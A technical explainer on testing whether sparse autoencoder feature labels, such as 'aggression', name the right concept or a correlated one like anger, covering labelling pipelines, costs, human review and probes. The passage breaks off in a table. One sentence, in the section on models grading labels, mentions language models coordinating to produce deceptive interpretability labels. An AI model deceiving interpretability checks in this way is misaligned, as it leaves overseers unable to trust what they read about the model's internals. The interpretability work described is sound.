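# Automated checks that a sparse autoencoder feature tracks its labelled concept and not a correlated one

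## What does it mean to say that a feature represents aggression?

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next piece of text. Anyone with access to the model can read the numbers, but a person can learn almost nothing from them in raw form. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a very large dictionary. Researchers give each feature a short label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code" or "aggression", and use the labelled features to study what the model represents, monitor it, or change how it behaves.

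Feature labels are hypotheses, and some are wrong. A feature labelled "aggression" may track anger, violence, or swearing instead. Passages that contain one of these usually contain the others, so the feature's examples fit the label whichever one it tracks. Automated checks are meant to catch this kind of error in dictionaries too large for anyone to read through. The right check depends on what the label means, and "this feature represents aggression" can mean at least three things.

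### From activations to features

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Interpreting these numbers one at a time mostly fails. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that models store more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept a pattern spread over many numbers. A single neuron therefore responds to many unrelated inputs. An SAE is used to find the patterns.

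The best-known large example comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE has two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each feature responds to an activation:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $D$ numbers, and $i$ numbers the features from 1 to the dictionary size $F$. The encoder weights $e_i$ are another list of $D$ numbers. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The offset $b_i$ works as a threshold, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The output $f_i(x)$ is one number, the activation of feature $i$.

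The decoder then rebuilds the original list from the features:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The rebuilt activation is $\hat{x}$, and $c$ is a constant list that the decoder always adds. Each $d_i$ is a list of $D$ numbers, the decoder direction of feature $i$, which enters the sum in proportion to how strongly the feature responds. Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ together so as to make the following loss small:

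$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over the training tokens, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active feature, which pushes most features to zero on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without changing the reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few feature activations for each token.

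In an invented example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder weights equal the decoder directions, every threshold $b_i$ is −1, and $c$ is zero. For the activation (3, 1), the feature activations are 2, 0 and 1.6. The rebuilt activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.96, 1.28), and the squared error is 0.08. Without the third feature, the error would be 2. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that feature adds 0.16 to the penalty but cuts the error by 1.92, so training keeps it.

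Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. The reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the dictionaries missed up to 35% of the variance at that layer.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't measure whether a feature matches a human word, so this has to be checked after training. If anger and aggression nearly always occur together, a direction that stands for both at once can lower the loss about as well as a direction for aggression alone. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that SAEs with too few features merge correlated concepts.

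### What a feature's examples look like

To find out, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE and collect the passages on which the feature's activation is above zero. These are its activating examples. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet the strongest were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Another responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and got the label "transit infrastructure". A display for an imaginary feature with the label "aggression" might look like this:

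| Feature's activation | Passage, with the most active word in bold |
|---|---|
| 9.4 | "Say that again and I'll **break** your jaw," he roared. |
| 8.8 | Livid, she **hurled** the bottle at her brother's head. |
| 8.1 | Furious supporters **attacked** the referee's car. |
| 2.7 | He **slammed** the door and would not speak to anyone. |
| 0.5 | All night the storm **battered** the harbour wall. |

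The labeller, usually another language model, sees mostly the top of such a list. Both "aggression" and "anger" fit the top three rows. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) contains an example of a doubtful label, for a feature active on the word "growing" in one text. The automatic label described first-person verbs about the passage of time, which fits "growing" well enough, but the feature's strongest examples suggested verbs that take a body part as an argument.

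Weak activations cause a different problem. The critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It argues that the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text where the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, and that the name fits under 10% of the feature's activations, a figure the author estimated by eye from a published graph. Templeton and colleagues also report that their features become less specific as activations weaken, but they worry about it less because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. How much it matters seems to depend on the use, so a label is incomplete unless it states the activation strengths at which it holds. For example, the "aggression" label needs to hold at 0.5 for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature exceeds zero, but not for someone who only looks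 at activations above 8.

### Three claims in one label

In one sense, the label means that the feature responds to aggression and to little else. This is the response claim, and it can be tested with two measures. A label's recall is the share of the feature's activating examples that the label fits, and its precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues measured recall, which they called specificity, by having a language model grade about 1,000 activating examples per feature on a scale from 0 to 3. They had more trouble measuring precision, because it requires texts about the concept that were chosen independently of the feature, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its displayed examples suggest.

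Showing that a feature responds to "little else" is the hard part, as one of the researchers' examples illustrates. The feature was active on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried the same typo in C and Scheme, and it was active there too. To check whether it responded to typos in general, they put "rihgt" into an English sentence, and it was inactive. The feature also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, which ruled out "typos in code" and left "errors in code" as the label. Each test used a text on which two candidate labels predicted different things. The researchers had to think of every rival label themselves, and they did not claim that the feature covers all errors in code.

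The use claim is that the model internally uses the feature when it processes aggression, for instance when it determines whether a message is a threat. The control claim is that changing the feature changes how aggressive the output is. Researchers test control by steering, which adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations as it runs, or by ablation, which removes the feature's contribution.

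An addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has some evidence for all three. It responded to a function that adds numbers and to a function that calls an adding function, but not to one that multiplies. It ranked among the ten features with the strongest estimated contribution when the model worked through code containing an addition. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at five times its maximum activation while the model read a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

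One of these claims can also be true without the others. In the least intuitive case, editing along a direction controls the output even though the unedited model doesn't use that direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, illustrates this with a small calculation based on earlier work by Makelov and others. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers, and the output is the sum of the last two. Text A gives (2, 0, 1) and text B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. The first number also distinguishes the texts, but it doesn't affect the output. Now change B to match A along the direction (1, 1, 0) only. B becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit is a complete success by the standard of control, even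 though it didn't change the third number, which produces the difference in the unedited model.

If a model has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature on one of them may change nothing, even though the model normally relies on that feature. A concept may also be spread across several features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) selected SAE features by their causal effect on a model's naming of emotions and found an average of 3.3 per layer for each emotion. If aggression is spread out in the same way, one feature with that label will cover only part of it.

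A feature's effect on the model's output can also mislead us about what the feature responds to. Angry characters in stories tend to shout insults and throw things, so turning up a feature that responds only to anger would plausibly produce more aggressive text. This would seem to confirm the incorrect label "aggression".

### What counts as evidence

These claims need different evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues set out a rubric with three levels for four kinds of claim. Three correspond to response, use and control. The fourth, prediction, concerns whether a feature works well as a detector, regardless of what it means.

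| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description (response) | A label that rests only on selected activating examples | The label predicts, for unseen texts of both kinds, whether the feature responds | Hard negatives and counterexamples; the label separates the feature from similar ones |
| Prediction or diagnosis | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, next to a relevant baseline | Predictions that carry over to new settings and are well calibrated; rivals get the same supervision; checks for confounding and leaked data |
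| Mechanistic role (use) | Features active together, or behaviour that changes in a test without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Counterfactual texts that vary the meaning; controls for reconstruction error; tests of other pathways |
| Task control (control) | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a look at other abilities | Matched selection and baselines; tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

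A hard negative is a text that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature. For an "aggression" feature, a recipe is an easy negative, since any roughly correct label will predict that the feature is inactive there. If the feature really tracks aggression, a passage about a furious man who harms nobody is a hard negative. The control for reconstruction error is needed because replacing $x$ with an edited $\hat{x}$ discards whatever the SAE failed to capture, and that loss alone may change the model's behavior. Adding only the intended change to the original $x$ avoids this problem. That change is the new value of $f_i$ minus the old value, multiplied by $d_i$.

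The rubric grades claims in a stated setting, but it has no pass marks and does not specify how many hard negatives are enough or how hard they must be. Its top level for feature descriptions also combines two requirements, and a description can meet one without the other. If a dictionary contains only one feature related to anger and aggression, the label "aggression" will distinguish that feature from all the others but may still name the wrong concept. Counterexamples are therefore the more important requirement for checking whether a feature tracks aggression or something correlated with it. Finding them requires knowing where the boundary lies between aggression and related concepts such as anger.

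### Aggression, anger and hostility

Psychologists have worked on that boundary for decades. In *The Aggression Questionnaire*, Buss and Perry (1992) had 1,253 college students rate how well statements about hitting, arguing, temper and resentment described them. They found four groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and these groups held up across three successive samples. Physical aggression (for example, "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person") and verbal aggression are behaviours that involve hurting or harming others. Anger ("I have trouble controlling my temper") is an emotion, a state of bodily arousal that prepares a person for aggression. Hostility ("When people are especially nice, I wonder what they want") is an attitude of ill will and a sense of injustice. The scheme is still in use, and *When digital engagement becomes dysregulated*, a 2026 study,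 scores adolescents on the same four scales.

Three invented sentences show each without the others:

- Aggression: "The collector, who bore the shopkeeper no grudge and felt perfectly calm, broke two of his fingers and went to lunch."
- Anger: "When the laptop lost her chapter for the second time she shook with fury, closed the lid gently and went for a walk."
- Hostility: "Over the years he had come to assume, without much heat, that his neighbours wished him ill and deserved none of their luck."

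In people, anger, hostility and aggression are loosely related. Anger correlated at .48 with both physical and verbal aggression and at .45 with hostility. Hostility correlated at only .28 with physical and .25 with verbal aggression, and these fell to .08 and .03 when Buss and Perry held anger constant. A model with a single underlying trait fitted the data poorly. The scales differed most clearly in their correlation with general emotionality, which was .43 for anger and .52 for hostility, but .04 for physical and .09 for verbal aggression. The total score correlated with emotionality at .35, which concealed this difference.

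Buss and Perry also use "aggression" for the sum of all four scales. If a feature tracks anger, the label "aggression" is merely too broad in that sense, but it is wrong in the narrow sense of behaviour, in deeds or words, meant to hurt or harm someone. Someone has to choose between these senses before any check can show whether the label is right, and this report uses the narrow one from here on. Even the narrow sense has unclear boundaries. One of the verbal aggression statements is "I tell my friends openly when I disagree with them", which few people would count as an attempt to harm.

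These concepts seem to lie close together inside language models too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged the model's activations over the stories to get one direction per emotion. When they sorted the directions into ten clusters, anger, hostility and frustration landed in the same one. The words the "angry" direction made most likely were "anger", "angry", "rage", "fury" and an expletive, so swearing is close by as well. These directions are averages over stories and did not come from an SAE, and the researchers say a much simpler model of word meanings would probably show a similar structure. Still, to separate anger from hostility, an SAE has to distinguish between similar directions.

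### An invented corpus

A made-up collection of texts makes the difficulty countable. Suppose there are 10,000 passages. A passage is angry if someone in it feels anger, and aggressive if someone in it acts or speaks to cause harm. The counts are as follows:

| | Aggressive | Not aggressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not angry | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

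For two yes-or-no properties, the correlation is the product of the two agreeing cells minus the product of the two disagreeing cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

$$\phi = \frac{180 \times 9{,}780 - 20 \times 20}{\sqrt{200 \times 9{,}800 \times 200 \times 9{,}800}} \approx 0.90$$

This correlation is deliberately much higher than the .48 among the students. The students' figure compares people's ratings of their own habits, which is little evidence of how often the two concepts share a passage, and nobody has measured the correlation in the text used to train SAEs. With the same totals and a correlation of .48, about 98 passages would be both angry and aggressive, and 204 would be only one of the two. At 0.90, only 40 passages are angry or aggressive but not both. A feature that responds to exactly the 200 angry passages and one that responds to exactly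 the 200 aggressive passages therefore behave identically on the other 9,960.

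## Why can people not check the labels by hand?

People can often check the label of a single feature by hand. Suppose a feature that tracks anger in the invented corpus is labelled "aggression", and 20 of the 200 passages it responds to contain no aggression. Someone who reads 20 of the 200 at random will find two of these on average, with about an 11% chance of finding none. A careful reader who considers "anger" as an alternative label would probably notice the error. But someone would have to do this for every feature in the dictionary and think of the right alternative each time. Many people also read only the strongest examples, where the two concepts may always occur together.

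### The hours

According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a typical dictionary has 16,384 to 262,144 features, while a typical manual study covers around a hundred. Google's page for one of its public SAE collections, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists dictionaries with up to 1 million features. Each layer of a model also needs its own dictionary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used SAEs with only 16,384 features each, but at all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, which makes about a million features in total.

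Human studies have covered far fewer features. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features from one model and seven judged 192 from another. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, or 405 in all. According to McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), the largest public collection of human labels covers 722 features.

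In Kim and colleagues' work, one author took about eight hours to judge 233 features, or about two minutes each, with a language model's notes to consult. The table extends this pace to whole dictionaries. Its last column instead assumes 15 minutes per feature, a guess at the time needed to think of a rival label and try a few sentences.

| Features in the dictionary | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 15 minutes each |
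|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 546 | 4,096 |
| 262,144 | 8,738 | 65,536 |
| 1 million | 33,333 | 250,000 |
| 34 million | 1.1 million | 8.5 million |

At the faster pace, one person could read the smallest dictionary in about 14 working weeks. The next would take more than four years, and the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained would take over 500 years.

Much of the work of checking labels by hand might not carry over to the next dictionary. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related features from the SAE with 1 million features and looked for counterparts among the published features of the SAE with 34 million. It found counterparts for only 7, but the published list was probably incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

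### How a language model writes a label

Researchers therefore use a language model, called the explainer, to write the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the steps. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, picked the 20 that activated a neuron most, and gave them to GPT-4 along with the neuron's activations. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

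OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons. Most explanations scored poorly, and those written by people were still better. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported high error rates even among the explanations with the highest confidence.

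The pipeline for SAE features is similar. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version:

1. Run the model and the SAE on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens, from weak activations as well as strong ones.
3. Put double angle brackets around the active words in each passage, and list the activation of each marked token after it.
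4. Ask the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, to describe what the marked words and passages have in common. The last line of its answer is the label.

For the imaginary "aggression" feature, the explainer would get the sentence about the thrown bottle with "hurled" in brackets and the number 8.8 after it. The instructions call for a short description, allow the explainer to ignore uninformative examples, and include the rule "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." This keeps labels readable, but if "anger" and "aggression" fit the examples equally well, the explainer has to drop one, and a user who sees only the label can't tell that there was an alternative.

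For some features, there are no examples to show the explainer. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one dictionary of about 131,000 never responded anywhere in the 10 million tokens.

The label also depends on which examples the explainer is given. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples are often too narrow, while labels based on the whole range can be too broad. One feature got the label "the concept of a buffer" from its strongest examples. The full range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a label that mentioned these predicted the feature's activity better. Another feature's strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but with weaker examples mixed in, the explainer produced a label about prepositions, articles and possession.

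An anger feature could go wrong in both ways. Its strongest examples might all be violent, which suggests the label "aggression". Adding weaker examples would bring in angry people who harm nobody. The explainer might then choose "anger", or something vague such as "emotional conflict", which fits all the examples but doesn't distinguish anger from aggression.

Newer pipelines mix the two kinds of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds a vagueness filter, in which a language model gives low marks to umbrella labels and lists of unrelated things. This would probably remove "emotional conflict", but it wouldn't remove "aggression" from an anger feature, because that label is specific and seems to fit the examples.

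Many researchers look up labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where a small model, Gemini Flash Lite, writes them by default. Karne tested such labels by choosing features that were labelled as tracking content and responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. He then gave the model the same sentence in Serbian. The features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to an English rewording. That figure is an upper bound, because he had chosen features that already worked in English and Russian. The pattern was the same with labels from Claude Sonnet, a stronger model. Neither model's labels indicated this limit.

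### What the labels cost

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that automatically interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. A year later Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at $200 per million features. Grading each label on 100 passages with a model of the same size cost them roughly 30 times as much as writing it.

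*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives more recent figures, comparing a label written in one go with one that a language model tests and revises over four rounds. The last row below is calculated from the two-minute pace above and the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts.

| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 262,144 features |
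|---|---|---|
| One attempt, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $52 |
| Four rounds of tests, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $1,600 |
| Four rounds of tests, GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.12 | $33,000 |
| Two minutes of a person's time | $2.33 | $612,000 |

The GPT-5.4 figure may be too low, since the same estimation method gave only a third of the measured cost for GPT-4o mini. Even so, automated testing is far cheaper than human reading. It costs far more than labelling a feature in a single attempt, but the extra testing seems to produce better labels. By Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's own metrics, a revised label scored higher than the first attempt for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, although they tried Claude 4 Sonnet on only 60 features.

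### What people get wrong

More human readers would not necessarily improve the labels. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers rated 30 features per SAE, using the 20 strongest examples of each. They expected to be overconfident about some features that respond to several things, and to miss some abstract ones. The raters for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* also concentrated on the strongest examples, while those for *Jumping Ahead* saw the full range.

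These studies mostly tested whether a feature has a clear explanation at all. An anger feature does, so it would pass whether its label was "anger" or "aggression". Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) wrote a description of each feature and, similarly, rated how interpretable it was. They gave random SAE features an average of 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons 32.6. These ratings are a reason to prefer SAE features to neurons, but they don't measure how many of the descriptions were right.

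People also tend to settle for a short, familiar phrase. McCann looked at the 722 features that experts had labelled for the same project and found only 235 different labels, averaging three words. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features. In separate notes, the experts wrote that some of these respond in "algebra contexts" or mainly in prepositional phrases. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a hedge such as "mostly" or "except". So the experts often knew that a label was incomplete, but anyone who reads only the label misses that information.

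McCann argues, without testing it, that labels written by language models must be at least this repetitive. A shared label isn't always an error, since features in different layers may all respond to plural nouns. Still, the habit of settling for a common phrase is a risk when the candidates are as close as anger, hostility and aggression, because there is little reason to look for another word once one seems to fit.

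Human labels no longer seem clearly better than automatic ones. EleutherAI found that labels one of its researchers wrote for 35 features were similar to model-written labels for 350 features, though the comparison is rough with only 35 human labels. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels from Llama and Claude were about as good as human ones.

### Models on both sides

People can't grade all the labels if they can't read them all, so most pipelines use a second language model, the scorer, to grade them. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop because an error that both models share can go undetected. They also cite earlier work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

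A partial remedy is to have different models write and grade the labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and grade the other's. This should help with quirks of a single model, but less with associations that most models have learned from similar training text. It doesn't help when anger and aggression occur together in the test passages, which would mislead even a perfect human or model grader.

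Agreement between graders, whether human or automatic, is also weak evidence that the labels are right. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), three people repeated the explainer's and scorer's work on 30 features, and their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people agreed on whether an interpretation was plausible for 92.5% of features, but agreement fell to 70% when they had to choose one of three possible relations for each feature. These figures suggest that people and models understand labels in much the same way, at least for coarse judgements.

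A human test for *SAEExplainer* (2026) comes closer to checking whether a label names the feature's concept or a correlated one. Three annotators judged 50 features each. For each feature, they saw the label and two texts with similar meanings, and had to pick the one that activated the feature. An anger feature labelled "aggression" could fail this test, but only if some of the pairs contrasted anger with aggression.

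### DECODE

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive program, to bring back human judgement without making people read everything. They tried it on the 16,384 features of one SAE for Google's model Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the program shows 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the activation range, and labels from three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three automatic metrics measure how well each label separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't, which gives nine scores per feature. Llama is the scorer for two of the metrics, so it also scores its own labels.

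The program treats agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do when several people code the same interview. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. An explainer that wrote $p$ phrases gives each of them a weight of $1/p$, so that long labels don't count for more. The consensus score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k} \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, W_k$$

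where $n_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in it. The score is 1 if every phrase belongs to a group that all three explainers share. A group from a single explainer adds nothing.

Suppose two explainers describe the anger feature as "aggressive behaviour" and "violent or aggressive acts", while the third gives two phrases, "physical aggression" and "angry outbursts". The aggression group has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and includes all three explainers. The anger group has a weight of 0.5 and includes only one explainer, so it counts for zero. The consensus score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83, which is high even though the formula excludes the only correct phrase.

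An expert uses this evidence to sort features into five categories in three stages. In the first, the expert compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions. In one pair, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate on its own, and an expert could see that the boundary between them was arbitrary only by comparing the two. In the second stage, the expert decides whether the labels fit the examples. If they don't, the expert decides in the third stage what went wrong.

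After each of the expert's decisions, the program retrains a classifier that will categorise the features the expert never reads. The program also suggests which features to read next, starting with typical ones, then those the classifier categorises with low confidence, and finally those that two other classifiers categorise differently.

Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each completed all the stages in about two hours. The first number in the table is how many features the expert put in the category by hand, and the second is the total after the classifier sorted the rest.

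| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels capture what the examples share | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
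| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

The experts agree that roughly half of the features have good labels and that most of the others have no clear pattern to describe, so better explainers would not help with them. The small categories are much less reliable. "Missed syntax" covers 70 features for one expert and 1,187 for another, and each total is based on a handful of decisions.

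To measure quality, Kim and colleagues used the 233 features that at least one expert had fully categorised by hand. One of the researchers categorised them again without seeing the experts' answers, but after reading Claude Opus 4.8's explanations of its own choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this reference set is one person's judgement, made with help from a language model. They compared the other categorisations with it using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the features in a category without adding wrong ones, averaged over the five categories.

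| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, hand-made decisions only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's decisions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert, both together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

Human reading improved on the automatic scores, which identified only 10% of the noisy features and rated 58% of them as well-explained. The experts' sessions recovered 67% to 87%. But the judgements lost most of this quality when the classifier extended them to other features. The program was designed to pick difficult features for the experts, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones, but nobody has measured this.

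The group's 0.62 doesn't measure the classifier, because the reference set included only features that at least one of the three experts had judged by hand. It is therefore no evidence about the other 16,151 features. Most of the improvement came from replacing the classifier's decisions with human ones, which corrected a net 158 labels. Majority votes corrected a net 9.

For the anger feature with the label "aggression", the classifier would be little help even with perfect training data. It judges labels without any text, using only 11 numbers per feature that summarise the scores, the consensus and the activations. A wrong label that all three explainers share can have the same numbers as a correct one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when different errors have identical numbers. The five categories also don't include one for a label that names a neighbouring concept.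 An expert who noticed the error might choose "missed context", and one who didn't would choose "well-explained".

Kim and colleagues knew that the explainers might share a bias, and added the metrics as a second check. But the metrics compare activating examples with random other passages, which will rarely contain aggression without anger. Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores, and the third looked at them but never changed a decision because of them.

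The explainers' shared phrases had more influence. One expert read them before the examples and later reversed three decisions. For one feature the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched the examples for that word, found few matches and rejected the labels, but later saw that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. The other two experts formed their own view of the examples first and made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend looking at the examples first, which should at least give a reader the chance to think of a different word, such as "anger", before seeing "aggression" repeated in the labels.

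Another expert asked for a box where users could type in new text and see whether the feature responds. DECODE doesn't have one. The sentence about the woman who shakes with fury and gently closes her laptop would be a good one to try.

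## How does a feature or its label end up on a neighbouring concept?

Suppose a feature labelled "aggression" activates on a sentence about a woman who shakes with fury and gently closes her laptop. The sentence describes anger without aggression, so the label is doubtful, but the error could have arisen in three places. The language model may not distinguish anger from aggression at the layer where the SAE is applied. The model may distinguish them, but the SAE may combine them in one feature. Or the SAE may have a clean anger feature that the explainer mislabelled. A new label fixes only the mislabelled feature. A mixed feature requires a different SAE, and if the model itself merges the concepts, no SAE at that layer can separate them.

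### Telling the errors apart

A researcher can use passages that contain one concept but not the other to find where the error arose. The invented corpus has 40 of these, and a real test would need many more. The researcher runs them through the model and trains a linear probe on the resulting activations. The probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled texts how much weight to give each number in an activation. If it correctly sorts unseen passages into calm aggression and harmless anger, the activations contain the distinction. The researcher then checks which of the same passages activate the feature.

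| Where the error arose | Linear probe on the model's activations | Feature labelled "aggression" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Cannot separate calm aggression from harmless anger | Cannot separate them either |
| SAE | Separates them | Responds to both |
| Explainer | Separates them | Responds to harmless anger but not to calm aggression |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAE features on a concept with clear right answers, the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with the SAE feature with the most similar direction. None of the SAEs they tried from Google's public collection identified the letter as well as the probes did. The probes could read the letter from the activations, so the loss must have happened in the SAEs.

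A probe can fail because it reads the wrong layer. Sofroniew and colleagues compared statements that someone was feeling an emotion with statements that they were not. At the emotion word, early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar readings for both, and the reading for the negated statement dropped to nearly zero only in later layers. An SAE on an early layer would therefore have trouble separating "angry" from "not angry", however well it was trained.

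A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. The same researchers trained a classifier to pick a speaker's emotion out of 15, using dialogues in which some speakers hid what they felt. On held-out dialogues with hidden emotions, it was right 76% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, and they suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data. A probe for anger and aggression should therefore also work on texts from a different source than its training texts. Even then, it would show only that the distinction is present in the model, which might not use it.

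### One feature for two concepts

Now suppose the model does separate the two concepts. It represents anger and aggression as perpendicular directions of length 1, but the SAE has only one feature for both. In the invented corpus, 180 passages have the activation (1, 1), where the first number is for anger and the second is for aggression. Another 20 have (1, 0), 20 have (0, 1), and the rest have (0, 0).

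The calculation is short if the encoder weights equal the decoder direction $d$ (researchers call such weights tied), $d$ has length 1, and there is no threshold, constant or sparsity penalty. The feature then rebuilds an activation $x$ as $(d \cdot x)\,d$, with a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. The first term adds up to 400 over the corpus whatever the direction, so the best direction is the one that makes the sum of the second term largest:

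$$\sum_x (d \cdot x)^2 = d^\top M d, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 200 & 180 \\ 180 & 200 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the numbers of angry and aggressive passages, and the other two entries are the number of passages that are both. The sum is largest along the top eigenvector of $M$, which is the direction that $M$ stretches the most. Multiplying $M$ by (1, 1) gives (380, 380), so the top eigenvector is (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1, and the sum is 380. This direction is exactly halfway between anger and aggression and has a cosine of 0.71 with each.

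| Direction of the feature | Error on the 180 passages with both | Error on the 20 with anger only | Error on the 20 with aggression only | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 180 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Aggression | 180 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
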